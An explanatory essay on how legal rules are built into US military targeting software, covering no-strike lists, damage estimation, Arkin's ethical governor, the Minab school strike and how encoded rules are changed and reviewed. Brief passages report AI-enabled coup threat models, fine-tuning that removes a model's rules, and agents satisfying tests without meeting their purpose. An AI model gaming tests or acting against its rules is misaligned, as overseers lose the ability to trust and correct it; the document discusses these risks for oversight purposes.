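The first three rows follow the Joint Chiefs of Staff's *No-Strike and the Collateral Damage Estimation Methodology* (2015). A classified edition has since replaced it, according to Defense Daily, so current practice may differ. The other rows vary by system.

### Lists and damage estimates

A no-strike list names places that forces must not attack, such as hospitals, schools, mosques and embassies. Under the 2015 instruction, staff start a list by searching a military intelligence database for certain five-digit codes. Code 49610, for example, covers grammar schools and high schools. If an analyst has given a school the code for a barracks, the search will not find it, and the school may be missing from the list even though nobody decided to remove it.

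The combatant commander, who runs US operations in a region, or a delegate must approve taking a site off the list, and staff must record when and why they removed it. Commanders can skip these steps if troops are taking fire from the site, or if intelligence confirms a military use and the strike is urgent. Adding a site is easier, since a command may list one that nobody has verified yet. This makes sense because wrongly adding a site usually does less harm than wrongly removing one. But when a command updates its list, it may review only the additions and deletions, which can't catch a building that became a school after someone coded it as military.

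The lists also depend on the people who compile them. Hegseth made a 90 percent cut to the civilian-harm teams that helped compile them, according to *Pentagon probe points to U.S. missile hitting Iranian school* (The Public's Radio). The cut leaves fewer people to propose new entries, though it doesn't change existing ones.

US forces use collateral damage estimation to predict harm to civilians near a target. An analyst looks up a distance for the chosen weapon and measures outward from the target. If no protected site lies within that distance, the estimate is "low" and the analysis stops. Otherwise the analyst works up through five levels, trying options such as a fuze that lets the warhead bury itself before it explodes. The number of civilian casualties is estimated only at the fifth level.

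The distances reflect a judgment about acceptable risk. At the first three levels, they are set to keep the chance of a serious wound below 10 percent for someone standing in the open. Suppose a school stands 180 meters from a target. If a new table shortens a weapon's distance from 200 meters to 170, the estimate for the school changes from high to low, and nobody goes on to count the pupils. Lawyers should know about the new table because it changes which strikes get a closer look, though the new distance may well be more accurate. Defense Daily quotes an argument for recalibrating the method, and recalibration could correct estimates that are too low as well as too high.

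The casualty count also includes legal judgments. Analysts leave out voluntary human shields, whom the Joint Chiefs regard as taking part in the fighting, but count people the enemy forced or tricked into being there. They also leave out unknown people who happen to walk or drive past. In the 2015 edition, the Joint Chiefs changed how analysts treat forced human shields and listed the change alongside edits to make the terminology more consistent and the text easier to read.

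If the casualty estimate exceeds a cutoff, the decision moves to a higher level of command, in some cases to the defense secretary or the president. The cutoff is not a legal limit, because the proportionality rule has no fixed number. Raising the cutoff from five to ten would not change that rule, but lower-ranking officers would apply it in more cases.

The Department of Defense removed the cutoff from its doctrine in 2018, Defense Daily reported. Sarah Holewinski of Human Rights Watch objected that without such a number, nothing forces commanders to discuss how many civilian deaths are acceptable. The department answers that its estimation process is rigorous and that it routinely updates the method. The removal also makes it harder to inventory the legal rules in military software, because any remaining cutoff may appear only in the orders for a particular operation.

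### Arkin's ethical governor

Written rules are the easiest kind to inspect. The clearest published design for them is the "ethical governor", which Ronald Arkin, a roboticist at Georgia Tech, described with two colleagues in 2009. They named it after the governor that kept James Watt's steam engine running within safe limits. The program sits between a robot's control system and its weapons and blocks any proposed attack that breaks the rules.

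Each rule, which Arkin calls a constraint, is a record with a plain-language description, a source in the law of armed conflict or the rules of engagement, a switch that makes it active or inactive, and a logical formula. A constraint either prohibits an attack or obliges the robot to make one. When the control system proposes an attack, the governor checks it in four steps:

1. It turns sensor data and mission information into statements, such as "the target is inside the kill zone" or "the target is near a medical facility".
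2. It tests every active prohibition against those statements. If any prohibition applies, it blocks the attack and reports which one.
3. It tests the obligations. At least one, such as an order to engage enemy convoys, must apply, or the robot holds its fire.
4. It searches the available weapons and release points for the combination that would do the least harm. If that harm is still too great for the target's importance, which Arkin's team rated from 1 to 5, it blocks the attack.

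The system can attack only if it has an obligation to attack and no prohibition applies, so someone can loosen it either by deleting a prohibition or by adding an obligation. Reviewers who watched only the prohibitions would miss added obligations. Arkin stored the law of armed conflict separately from the rules for each mission, and changing the stored law requires two-key permission.

His team demonstrated the governor with a simulated drone. In one test, the drone found enemy soldiers at a funeral in a cemetery, and the governor blocked the attack because the cemetery counted as a cultural landmark. In the other test, an enemy convoy had stopped between a hospital, an apartment building and a taxi. The governor selected a bomb release point that spared both buildings, though the bomb might have killed the people in the taxi.

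Both tests worked as the designers intended, but the program had correct information about everyone and everything on the ground. Arkin's team acknowledged that accurate identification was a major assumption. They had also invented the weapon data and the scale for acceptable harm. Neither test included a faulty sensor or a comparison with human operators. The tests are therefore weak evidence that a program would make lawful decisions in a real war, though they are good evidence that it can apply written rules consistently.

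The formulas themselves need checking against the law. The description of the cultural rule prohibits attacks on cultural property, but its formula blocks attacks on any identified target near such property. A lawyer who read only the description would not know that the formula is stricter. The formula also doesn't specify how close counts as "near".

Deciding that a target is "identified" involves an even larger unstated judgment about how much certainty is enough. In Arkin's design, sensors assign each possible target a degree of certainty, and someone sets the required level before each mission. If that level were too low, the system could kill the wrong people even if the governor applied every written rule perfectly.

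### How a threshold treats doubt

Suppose a program tracks 1,000 people, of whom 100 are fighters and 900 civilians. It gives each person a score and flags everyone above a threshold as a probable fighter.

| | Strict threshold | Looser threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Fighters flagged | 60 | 85 |
| Civilians flagged | 9 | 45 |
| Share of flagged people who are fighters | 87% | 65% |
| Fighters missed | 40 | 15 |
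| Share of all 1,000 people classified correctly | 95.1% | 94.0% |

A contractor could truthfully report that the looser threshold finds 25 more fighters and lowers overall accuracy by only about one percentage point. Accuracy barely changes because most people are civilians and the program still clears most of them. But the looser threshold adds 61 people to the list, and most of them (36) are civilians.

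The legal text is the same, but the program's treatment of doubt has changed. The Law of War Manual's presumption of civilian status doesn't include a number, so whoever picks the threshold supplies one. Lawyers should decide whether 65 percent is enough before an engineer makes it the default. Flagging someone is not the same as attacking them, and analysts may catch many of the mistakes, but they would have 130 people to check instead of 69.

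The same threshold can also give much worse results in another place. If only 20 of the 1,000 people were fighters and the program made errors at the same rates, the strict threshold would flag 12 fighters and about 10 civilians. Only about 55 percent of the flagged people would then be fighters, even though nobody had changed the software. An inventory should therefore record each threshold's value and where and on whom engineers tested it.

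The error rates may change with conditions. Air Force Times cites Pentagon figures published in 2024 on Maven, the department's targeting software. Maven correctly identified objects about 60 percent of the time, compared with 84 percent for human analysts, and its accuracy fell below 30 percent in conditions such as bad weather. Newer versions have probably improved, but a threshold that lawyers approved after tests in clear weather may still be far too loose in fog.

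### Rules inside a language model

A language model can contain legal judgments that nobody wrote down as rules. Training adjusts billions of numerical weights, and engineers cannot read from them how the model treats a wounded soldier. They have to give the old and new versions the same cases and compare the answers. Usually only the developer can retrain the model, so a company may change how the model applies the law without a government lawyer knowing.

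System instructions are text that the model receives before a user's request. They are much easier to read and change than weights. Someone could replace "list only confirmed military objectives" with "list likely military objectives" in a few seconds, and an officer using the model might never see either instruction.

Filters are programs, separate from the model, that block certain requests or answers. If an operator switches off a filter on attacks near hospitals, the model stays the same, so a test of the model alone would not detect the change.

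These parts also affect one another. A loose system instruction may have no effect for months because the model's training still leads it to refuse. If the developer then retrains the model for another purpose and the refusals stop, the instruction takes effect. An inventory that lists each part separately could miss this, so reviewers also need to examine the complete system as the military has installed it.

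### Changes that nobody labels legal

Retraining can loosen a rule in simpler programs too. Suppose a targeting program flags anyone who scores above 0.9, and the retrained version tends to give higher scores. People who used to score 0.8 are now flagged, even though the threshold in the file is still 0.9. The engineers may have meant only to improve the program's performance at night.

New data can do the same. An intelligence agency's list of suspected fighters reflects the agency's view of who counts as a fighter, so a list that included drivers and cooks would considerably widen the set of possible targets.

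Data goes stale when the facts on the ground change but nothing in the software does. In 2015, the Joint Chiefs addressed part of this problem by directing commands to make sure that the images behind a damage estimate were no more than 90 days old, or 180 days if a commander waived the limit and intelligence showed no sign of change. But the rule covered images of civilian sites near a target, and the Joint Chiefs noted that it set no standard for refreshing database entries. An old label on the target itself could therefore remain in the database with no deadline for checking it.

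### The Minab school strike

On February 28, 2026, the first day of the US-Israeli war on Iran, missiles hit an elementary school in Minab, in southern Iran, killing about 156 people, including some 120 children. The building had once been part of a neighboring Revolutionary Guard naval base. Satellite images show it had been fenced off by 2016 and had playgrounds and brightly painted walls, but the Defense Intelligence Agency still labeled it a military target, according to Just Security.

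The New York Times (2026) reported on March 11 that a preliminary military inquiry had found the United States responsible for the strike on the school. Ali and Stewart (2026), in *US may have struck Iranian girls' school after using outdated targeting data*, gave a similar account of the cause. According to later US press reports, summarized by the Chinese news site 凤凰网 in *五角大楼调查人员：美一系列失误致伊朗小学遭袭* (2026), an intelligence analyst had noticed the changes to the site in 2019 but recorded them in a system not connected to the main military database. Three sources also told CNN that the military had ignored repeated warnings to re-verify old intelligence, according to The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026).

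Most of this comes from anonymous officials, and the Pentagon has not published the findings that would confirm or correct it. In April, investigators submitted the findings to US Central Command, which runs operations in the region. An official quoted by Egypt Independent attributed the later delay to the need to examine failures that went back years. Lawmakers demanded the findings in July (Stewart and Ali, *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike*, 2026). In October, *Pentagon Plans to Withhold Report on US Massacre of Iranian Kids* (Common Dreams, 2026) reported that the Pentagon would hold them until after the midterm elections. It had still not released them by November 26, according to Newsweek's *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (November 2026).

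Accounts differ on AI's role in the deadly strike on a school in Iran. Maven lets staff plan strikes in a single program and cuts hours or days of work to minutes, according to Semafor's *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike*. Semafor's sources blamed human error, and officials told The New York Times in March that new technology was an unlikely cause. But 凤凰网 reported that investigators later found that Central Command staff had relied too heavily on Maven and that some had expected it to flag outdated information. Palantir, which makes Maven, replied that it is not responsible for the underlying data or for identifying flaws in the intelligence.

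CNN's report that staff received warnings is hard to reconcile with the claim that they were relying on Maven to warn them, unless the two accounts concern different programs or people. The New York Times reported that Anthropic's language model Claude was used alongside Maven to identify points of interest but did not directly create targets. None of these reports shows that Claude had any part in selecting the school.

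Legal responsibility is also in dispute. US officials have said that they would never deliberately target a school. Human Rights Watch's *Iran* (2026) argues that using outdated intelligence showed a failure to take all feasible precautions, a duty that applies regardless of intent. In September, a UN fact-finding mission found reasonable grounds to believe that the United States had acted recklessly and committed a war crime.

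Even if AI played no part in the error, the label on the school worked as an encoded legal rule. Staff and programs that relied on the database would have treated the building as a lawful target, although nobody had decided to permit attacks on schools. If the reports are right, reviewing only edits to the database would not have revealed the error, which was a failure to edit the entry.

The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets* describes a possible remedy in which software would compare target data with public services such as Google Maps and send mismatches to a person. This might have flagged the school, though an enemy could put false information on public maps. If CNN's sources are right, a warning that staff can ignore would not be enough. The program would have to withhold the target until someone had checked a recent image, and commanders would need enough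 analysts to do this for thousands of targets before a war began.

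## Choosing which rules are fixed and which can be updated

Anyone who builds a legal rule into military software has to decide how hard that rule should be to change. If press reports about the Minab school are right, a database still labeled the school as military years after someone should have changed the label. The interrogation memos are an example of the opposite failure, in which two lawyers secretly changed the government's working definition of torture.

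Entrenchment means making a rule hard or impossible to change later. An entrenched rule can withstand pressure from a frightened or impatient government, but it also preserves its authors' mistakes and can't adapt to a new treaty, a court ruling or better test results. An updatable rule can be corrected, but it is open to capture, meaning that the people it should restrain may take control of the procedure for changing it.

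A change that corrects a legal rule looks the same in the software as one that bends the rule to suit the people who control it. In both cases, an authorized official approves a new value and an engineer installs it. Likewise, government lawyers acting within their authority wrote both the August 2002 memo on torture and the 2023 revision of the Law of War Manual. Judging whether a change is sound requires examining the reasons for it, and people may reasonably disagree.

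Making every change harder is therefore a crude remedy. Suppose officials propose ten changes to a rule, eight sound and two bad. An extra approver who rejects a quarter of all changes at random will, on average, stop two sound changes and half a bad one. Adding the approver is worthwhile only if a bad change does more than four times as much harm as a sound one does good. An approver who can recognize bad changes is much more useful than one who only adds delay.

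### The democratic objection to fixed rules

People who write constitutions have long faced this problem. Dixon's *Constitutional amendment rules* reports that most commentators think amendment procedures exist so that people can correct earlier choices using new information and experience. But leaders can also use amendments to extend their own terms or weaken the courts, as Landau and Dixon describe in *Constraining Constitutional Change*, and these changes are often hard to reverse. Someone who gains control of an encoded rule could likewise change it and make it harder for anyone else to change it back.

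Entrenchment also takes decisions away from voters. *The Constructive Unamendability of the U.S. Constitution* compares unamendable rules to handcuffs because the rules bind even large majorities that want to change them. A permanent rule in a targeting program would be harder to defend than one in a constitution, because it might be the work of a contractor's engineers and a few department lawyers, all unelected. If Congress later passed a statute on the same subject, the program would still apply the old rule. The people who wrote the rule would also have known less than their successors, who will have seen the system used in a war.

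Making a rule permanent does not reliably favor restraint either, because the officials in power when a system is built decide which reading to fix, and they may choose a permissive one. If engineers had permanently built OLC's 2002 definition of torture into an interrogation program, President Obama's 2009 order could not have changed what that program allowed.

These are good reasons not to put a rule beyond the reach of Congress, but much weaker reasons to let the Department of Defense change a rule by itself. Voters did not choose the legal interpretations in the interrogation memos or the boat-strike memo, and couldn't have judged them while they were secret. The law of armed conflict also protects many foreigners, who can't vote in US elections. A designer should therefore decide, for each rule, who must not be able to change it. For example, a rule could be set up so that Congress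 can change it but the office that runs the targeting program can't, although Congress might loosen it too.

Patel (2025) reviews a book by University of Virginia law professor Ashley Deeks in *Peering into the 'Double Black Box' of National Security and AI*, and quotes Deeks's observation that only the executive has imposed substantive rules on its own national security AI. The executive branch therefore already writes the rules that should restrain it, without anyone having to seize control of the process.

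In Just Security's *The Double Black Box*, Deeks explains why this is risky even when officials act honestly. National security decisions are secret, and users often cannot tell how an AI system reached its recommendation. Both problems make it hard for outsiders to check the decision, and secrecy also encourages sloppiness and groupthink among insiders. She proposes giving a say to people with different missions and perspectives. A rule that needs five approvals from one small office may therefore be easier to capture than one that needs two approvals from separate institutions.

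### Why "fixed" is a weak promise in software

Anyone who can retrain or replace a system can remove a rule built into it. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar (2025), in *AI-Enabled Coups*, study how a small group might use advanced AI to seize power, including through military systems. They point out that any fine-tuning (further training of an existing model) could produce a model that acts against its original rules. Technical staff fine-tune models often, so a rule that exists only in a model's training could disappear unintentionally.

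Written rules are easier to inspect but no more permanent. An engineer can copy the program and leave one rule out. Even if the manufacturer burned the rule into a chip that nobody could edit, the department could buy a different chip.

Davidson and colleagues accept that a powerful leader could remove many safeguards, but they still think safeguards reduce the danger. Some safeguards, such as contract terms, can't be removed without another party's consent. It is also harder to justify removing a safeguard that imposes little burden and is well explained. Finally, many leaders may be opportunists who would act if it were easy but would not dismantle a barrier first. This last argument is a guess about motives, though it seems plausible for wartime reinterpretation, where officials usually want to solve an immediate problem.

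The same authors observe that laws are hard to establish and remove, while company policies are easy to adopt and drop. A rule that must last should therefore also exist outside the software, preferably in a statute. The statute could require every replacement system to include the rule and pass the same tests as the old one. The department could still break that law, but it couldn't end the rule through an ordinary upgrade.

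### A permanent core and tiers

A permanent core is a short list of rules that nobody in the executive branch may loosen. Davidson and colleagues tentatively suggest including a rule that fully autonomous weapons should never fire on a country's own citizens at home, which would leave human soldiers to deal with any domestic insurrection. The rule contains no number to adjust, and a violation would be obvious to most people. It would not have protected al-Awlaki, because he was in Yemen, and Davidson and colleagues warn that it could have dangerous edge cases.

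Even a permanent rule depends on definitions that people can change. Suppose a system may never attack someone who is surrendering, and it treats a person as surrendering once it is at least 50 percent confident that they are. Four updates then raise this threshold by 10 percentage points each, to 90 percent. The permanent rule is unchanged, but the system may now attack surrendering people whom it would previously have spared.

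Courts face the same difficulty with constitutions. A review in Jotwell of work by Dixon and Landau explains that if judges protect only a few fundamental principles, they miss amendments that do little harm separately but a great deal together. If judges strike down anything that might threaten democracy, they block too much. Software teams have an advantage because they can run the original version and the proposed one on the same cases. Reviewers should always compare the proposed version with the original, since each new version may differ only slightly from the one before it.

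A middle course is to make some rules harder to change than others. Dixon and Landau's *Tiered Constitutional Design* describes constitutions in which most provisions are fairly easy to change and a few are much harder. Military software could similarly let analysts update the position of an enemy vehicle immediately but require outside review before anyone changes the definition of an enemy vehicle. Davidson and colleagues suggest requiring more people to approve bigger changes to the objectives of large groups of autonomous weapons, and possibly letting a court veto unlawful orders.

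Landau and Dixon find that enforcement of tiers is often imperfect but still shows promise against antidemocratic changes. In software, the most likely failure is that someone puts a change in the wrong tier. A busy official might have approved the Joint Chiefs' 2015 change on forced human shields as a routine edit. Test results are a better guide than the proposer's description. If an update changes the system's answer in any sample case involving civilians, it should move to a higher tier. The rule that assigns changes to tiers needs the strongest protection, because otherwise someone could move a rule to the bottom tier and then rewrite it.

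Dixon also argues on Balkinization (2022) that amendment rules should be sensitive to time. One way to apply this to software would be to make its rules harder to loosen in the months after a major attack, when officials are under the most pressure. The drawback is that officials may also learn a lot in those months about what the system gets wrong.

### The law on a given date

Engineers could instead tie a system to the law as it stood on a set date, such as January 1, 2026. A secret memo written that February would not affect the system until someone moved the date forward, and reviewers could easily notice that change.

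But tying a system to the law as of a fixed date also preserves the law's mistakes. A system tied to January 1, 2023, would have lacked the presumption of civilian status that the Department of Defense added to its manual that July. A date also doesn't settle whose interpretation of the law to use. The manual differs in significant respects from the Red Cross's updated commentary on the Geneva Conventions, according to Just Security. And if "the law" includes OLC's opinions, a system tied to October 1, 2025, would incorporate the secret boat-strike memo. Engineers should therefore tie the rule to a list of named, published documents, each with its date.

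### Law-following AI

A system could also keep up with the law by itself. In *Law-Following AI*, O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues (2025) propose that AI agents, which carry out tasks on a computer, should refuse to break the law even when their users tell them to. They argue that language models can already read statutes and court decisions, so an agent could find the relevant law, keep track of changes and consult a lawyer in hard cases. Earlier scholars mostly imagined engineers translating a few laws into code. O'Keefe and colleagues think the case for law-following agents is strongest where agents exercise government power, and they include the military among the areas with a high potential for abuse.

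The proposal's main argument for using law instead of a developer's own values is legitimacy. Elected representatives make the law, independent judges interpret it, and there are established ways to settle disputes about it, whereas a developer's values come from a small group of employees. The proposal also answers much of the democratic objection, since an agent would change its behavior when Congress changed the law.

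Having an AI agent predict what a court would decide works less well in war, because courts seldom rule on targeting. O'Keefe and colleagues consider this approach but acknowledge that many rules binding the executive will probably never reach a court. If the agent accepts the executive's interpretation instead, one secret opinion from the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel could loosen the legal limits on every copy of the agent. If it relies on its own interpretation, it might reach "radically unorthodox" conclusions and act on them. O'Keefe and colleagues leave open whether Congress could require the government's AI agents to reject an interpretation that the president had adopted.

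They also worry about giving one judge the power to change what every agent does, so they suggest randomly chosen panels of district judges from around the country. Davidson and colleagues see the same danger in a committee that interprets an AI system's rules. If a supreme court declared that it now held all government power, soldiers would probably ignore it, but AI systems trained to defer completely to the court would obey.

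AI agents may also fail to follow the law as intended. *Superintelligence and Law* (2026) calls it a "tall order" to make them treat the law as binding, and notes that agents often find ways to satisfy a test without doing what it was meant to measure. *Legal Alignment for Safe and Ethical AI* (2026) adds that laws written for people may not suit AI that acts much faster and at a much larger scale. For example, an officer may judge each attack proportionate, but a program that recommends a thousand attacks a day could cause total harm that nobody has considered. This mismatch is a reason to keep the law itself open to change.

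Law-following AI is still at an early stage. *Proceedings of the 2025 Workshop on Law-Following AI* (O'Keefe, Winter and colleagues, 2026) describes it as "plausibly desirable". For now, a military could use an AI agent as a second check. The agent would compare each recommendation against the published law and send any conflict to a lawyer. It should not be able to approve a target that another rule forbids.

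### Changes that expire

The 2001 law authorizing force, which Barron relied on in 2010, had no end date. If a change to the rules expires unless renewed, officials have to defend it again after the crisis that produced it.

Patel notes a similar arrangement in surveillance law, where a special court periodically reviews the ground rules for a program that targets foreigners abroad without individual court orders. The program targeted nearly 300,000 foreigners in 2024. She suggests that the court could also use these reviews to examine the program's AI. The court is outside the agency that runs the program, which matters because officials who renew their own rules may soon do it by habit. Each renewal of an encoded rule should require new evidence and a reviewer who did not propose the original change.

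Designers must also decide what happens if nobody renews a temporary rule change. Usually the system would return to its previous version, which is reasonable if the change loosened the rules. If the change tightened them, returning to the previous version would make the system more permissive without anyone deciding that it should.

### Easy tightening and hard loosening

Military commands already make it easier to add a site to a no-strike list than to remove one. The same approach could extend to every encoded rule, so that changes that restrict what the system can do or recommend take effect quickly and changes that loosen those restrictions need a longer review. This is attractive because an attack can kill someone who should have been safe if a limit is missing, while an unnecessary limit may only delay an attack.

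One change to the rules can protect some people and endanger others. In the Lieber Institute's *Will Autonomy in U.S. Military Operations Centralize Legal Decision-making?* (2020), Deeks imagines a program that predicts how dangerous each interned civilian is, so that a military detains only those who pose a serious threat. Suppose the program scores 200 internees, 20 of whom would attack a nearby town if released.

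| | Hold anyone above 50 | Hold anyone above 80 |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous people held | 18 | 12 |
| Harmless people held | 40 | 10 |
| Dangerous people released | 2 | 8 |

Raising the cutoff to 80 counts as a tightening, because the program recommends detention less often. It frees 30 more harmless people, but it also releases six more attackers, which puts people in the town at greater risk. A system that defends a convoy involves a similar tradeoff. If it needs more certainty before firing on an approaching car, civilian drivers are safer, but the soldiers and any refugees traveling with them are in more danger.

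Officials could exploit a fast route for tightening rules by including a loosening in the same change. For example, a new damage table might lengthen the safety distance for a bomb that forces rarely use and shorten it for one they use every day. Honest tightening can also cause problems if staff can add sites to the no-strike list freely but almost never remove them. The list will then fill up with schools that closed years ago, and officers may stop trusting it.

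A better test is whether the change puts anyone at greater risk. The proposer should name each group affected, and the change should take the slower route, with a full review, if the risk to any group rises. Many changes that appear to tighten the rules would then need a full review. That is a real drawback, but the fast route would be safe for the remaining changes.

### Four sample rules

Most encoded rules have one part that should stay fixed and another that people need to update.

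| Rule | What to fix | What to leave open | When changes expire |
|---|---|---|---|
| **No attack on people who have surrendered** | The prohibition | How the system recognizes surrender | Never, but each new version faces the original tests |
| **Protected-site list** | The kinds of site that qualify | Individual sites | Removals for military use expire within days |
| **Identification threshold** | The required accuracy | The number that achieves it | After retraining or a move to a new region |
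| **Civilian-harm approval level** | The requirement to have one | The number | At the end of the operation |

The ban on attacking people who have surrendered belongs in the permanent core because it needs no numerical threshold and a new military situation is very unlikely to justify changing it. The rules for recognizing surrender may need to change, either to add a new signal, such as a soldier following a drone toward the other side's lines, or to respond to fighters who fake surrender in order to attack. A stricter test would put people who are genuinely surrendering at risk, so changes to these rules should go in the top tier.

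A permanently fixed list of protected sites would be dangerous, because schools and hospitals open, move and close. Making sites easier to add than to remove works fairly well, provided someone later verifies the additions. A removal based on military use should expire quickly. If fighters fire from a clinic on Monday and leave on Tuesday, the clinic should go back on the list unless someone shows that the fighters have returned. Labels that mark a building as a military target, like the one at Minab, should expire too.

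Fixing the identification threshold would achieve little, since retraining can change what a score of 0.9 means. It makes more sense to fix the required result, for example that at least 85 percent of the people the system flags in realistic tests must be fighters, and let engineers adjust the threshold to meet it. In the Lieber Institute's *Coding the Law of Armed Conflict* (2022), Deeks suggests showing users only high-confidence recommendations, and adds that choosing such cutoffs may force militaries to explain how they make these judgments now. In 2020 she warned that militaries might not want to put a flexible standard into code. Such reluctance would be understandable, but a program that flags people cannot work without a threshold.

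The civilian-harm approval level has the weakest case for being fixed. An elected government can reasonably let lower-ranking officers approve strikes expected to harm more civilians in a large war than in a small raid. An increase should last only for the operation that needed it, so that a wartime figure does not become the normal one. A decrease can also be dangerous, because waiting for a general's approval could delay a strike on a rocket crew that is shelling a town. The requirement that every operation have a set number should be fixed, because without one nobody can review an increase.

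## Authorizing and testing a change

Suppose a military program recommends fuel trucks as targets only when they supply enemy vehicles. The General Counsel then decides that fuel the enemy sells is also a "military objective", and a command asks engineers to make the program recommend trucks carrying that fuel too. This change would loosen the targeting rule, and its legal basis is contested. The United States has long held that it may attack goods whose sale sustains an enemy's war effort. In November 2015, its aircraft destroyed more than 100 Islamic State oil trucks in Syria after dropping leaflets to warn the drivers. Many scholars think selling oil is too remotely connected to fighting to make the oil a military objective.

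Change control is the procedure by which people propose, review, approve, install and record a change like this one. The US Department of Defense's configuration management handbook, MIL-HDBK-61, describes the usual steps for military equipment in general, and the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) describes them for government computer systems in its security controls. Both mostly guard against faulty parts, software bugs and intruders. NIST, for example, tells agencies to consider the security and privacy effects of a change before approving it, so a program office would have to add legal effects.

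### The request and its side effects

The command's request should quote the old and new rules in full and attach the legal opinion behind the change, with its date and confirmation that it is still in force. It should also identify the people the change puts at greater risk, here mainly truck drivers and anyone near the road.

Under the handbook, major changes need the government's approval, but for minor ones the government usually just confirms that the contractor classified them correctly. The fuel truck change alters one line of a rule and no hardware, so an engineer could call it minor in good faith. Program offices should therefore treat any change to an encoded legal rule as major, however short it is.

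NIST also calls for an impact analysis before anyone installs a change. An analyst would look for other parts of the system that depend on the rule, and in this case might find a serious problem in the program that estimates civilian harm, which nobody planned to change. Soldiers often drive the trucks that supply enemy tanks, so the program may count a truck's driver as a fighter. But civilian merchants probably drive many of the trucks that carry fuel for sale. Unless engineers correct the estimate too, the system will recommend attacks on these trucks and report zero expected civilian deaths.

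### Running both rules on the same cases

Reviewers can learn what a change permits by running the old and new rules on the same cases and reading the ones where the answers differ. Suppose testers take 2,000 recorded sightings of fuel trucks and get these results:

| Result | Trucks |
|---|---|
| Both rules reject | 1,684 |
| Both rules recommend | 118 |
| Only the new rule recommends | 196 |
| Only the old rule recommends | 2 |

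The program recommended 120 trucks under the old rule and 314 under the new one, which shows only that it has become more permissive. Examining the 196 newly recommended trucks reveals more. Suppose 150 of them carry fuel that the enemy is selling, which the command intended to target. Another 38 belong to merchants who have already paid for the fuel, so destroying it would cost the enemy nothing. The engineers can fix this error, which came from testing where a truck was loaded instead of who owned the fuel.

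The last eight trucks are taking enemy-owned fuel to hospitals that will pay for it on delivery. The program has applied the General Counsel's interpretation correctly, so lawyers need to review the result. They may not have thought of hospitals when they wrote the opinion. The two trucks recommended only under the old rule also need an explanation, because a change that only loosens the rule should not remove any targets. Perhaps the new rule rejects every truck with a blank entry for the fuel's origin.

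A comparison shows only the differences that the test cases bring out. If hospital deliveries make up 0.4 percent of sightings, a random sample of 200 has about a 45 percent chance of containing none. Testers should therefore add rare and dangerous cases on purpose, and keep some cases hidden from the engineers so that nobody can adjust the rule to pass them. Even if testers find no wrongful recommendations in 300 independent cases, the true rate in similar cases could still be as high as 1 percent, at the usual 95 percent level of confidence.

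Testers need to run a language model many times on the same question, because its answers can vary. Suppose a model recommends a truck as a target in 5 of 100 runs under its old instructions and 30 of 100 under the new ones. If testers ran each version once, about two-thirds of the time they would see the model reject the truck both times and conclude that nothing had changed.

The defense authorization act for fiscal year 2026 requires the Department of Defense to develop a standardized framework for assessing the AI models it uses, according to LawAI, a legal research institute. The department could include before-and-after comparisons in that framework.

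### Legal review of a modified weapon

Since the 1970s, Article 36 of Additional Protocol I has required a state that studies, develops, acquires or adopts a new "weapon, means or method of warfare" to determine whether international law would prohibit its use in some or all circumstances. The United States is not a party to the protocol, but it has conducted legal reviews of its weapons under its own policy since 1974.

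Article 36 does not mention modifications. In a 2006 guide to Article 36 reviews, the International Committee of the Red Cross advised states to review a weapon again if a modification alters its function. The US Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), usually called Directive 3000.09, explicitly requires a legal review of the acquisition, procurement or modification of autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons. The review must cover domestic and international law, and the law of war in particular.

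The usual questions in a weapons review don't fit the fuel truck change well. Reviewers traditionally ask whether a treaty bans the weapon, whether it causes unnecessary suffering, and whether forces can aim it at a lawful target. A missile guided by the new rule would pass, because it would do the same damage as before and an officer could still use it lawfully. Reviewers of the changed rule also have to ask whether forces may attack the 196 trucks.

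Deciding when to repeat the review is also difficult because a developer may retrain a model every few weeks. A full legal review each time would overwhelm the lawyers, and they would probably start approving updates without reading them. It makes more sense to run the comparison after every update and send lawyers the cases in which the recommendation changed.

### The senior review in Directive 3000.09

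The directive adds a second layer of approval for some autonomous weapons, meaning weapons that can select and attack targets without further action by an operator. The under secretary for policy, the under secretary for research and engineering, and the Vice Chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff must approve such a weapon before formal development. Before forces can use it, the weapon needs another approval from the same officials, except that the under secretary for acquisition replaces the one for research and engineering. The deputy secretary can waive these reviews in cases of urgent military need.

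A modified version of an approved weapon needs both reviews again if its algorithms, missions, operating environments, targets or expected enemy countermeasures "substantially differ" from the originals, so that the earlier approval no longer covers it. Whether a change requires new reviews therefore depends heavily on how broadly officials worded that approval. If they approved a drone to attack "vehicles supplying enemy forces", adding trucks that carry fuel for sale would probably require a new review. If they approved it to attack "enemy fuel trucks", the program office could argue that nothing had changed. A working group that includes representatives of the General Counsel and the Chairman's legal counsel advises on whether a weapon needs senior approval, but only when a service or agency asks it to.

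The fuel truck program would probably not need the senior review, because it only advises an officer. The Department of Defense directive exempts semi-autonomous weapons, which attack only targets that an operator has selected, from this review, and it does not cover systems that are not weapons. Adding a new rule to a drone that picks its own trucks might therefore require three senior signatures, while adding the same rule to software that recommends trucks to a busy officer might require none.

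*Defining Autonomy*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, argues that the directive should cover the software that selects targets and directs weapons as well as the weapons themselves. The paper does not call for a slower military. It warns that Russia is already learning from autonomous weapons in Ukraine and that "indefinite caution is not a neutral posture". Its definition would still cover only software that selects and attacks targets without further human intervention, so it would exclude a program that waits for an officer's approval. The House Armed Services Committee's defense bill for fiscal year 2027 would go further on this point by directing the Pentagon to extend the directive to mission planning, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Congress Wants Controls on How AI is Used for Targeting and Planning*.

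A small change can also turn an exempt weapon into one that needs review. Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* describes drones that can carry out a whole mission alone but that forces choose to use as semi-autonomous weapons. Its example is the Altius, made by the defense company Anduril, whose chief executive said in 2023 that an operator must make the final decision on each target. If someone turned off that requirement, the drone would become an autonomous weapon. The directive forbids commanders to do this without the senior review, unless another exemption applies, but to comply they must first recognize the change as a modification.

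The boundary can also move gradually. An operator may select a "specific target group", such as a particular formation of tanks, and leave a semi-autonomous weapon to attack it. Just Security describes a hypothetical swarm of drones that arrives 20 minutes later and finds that the tanks have scattered. The directive does not specify whether the drones may hunt for them one by one. An engineer might see lengthening the search from 20 minutes to two hours as a change to fuel use, but it could leave the drones choosing targets that no operator had seen.

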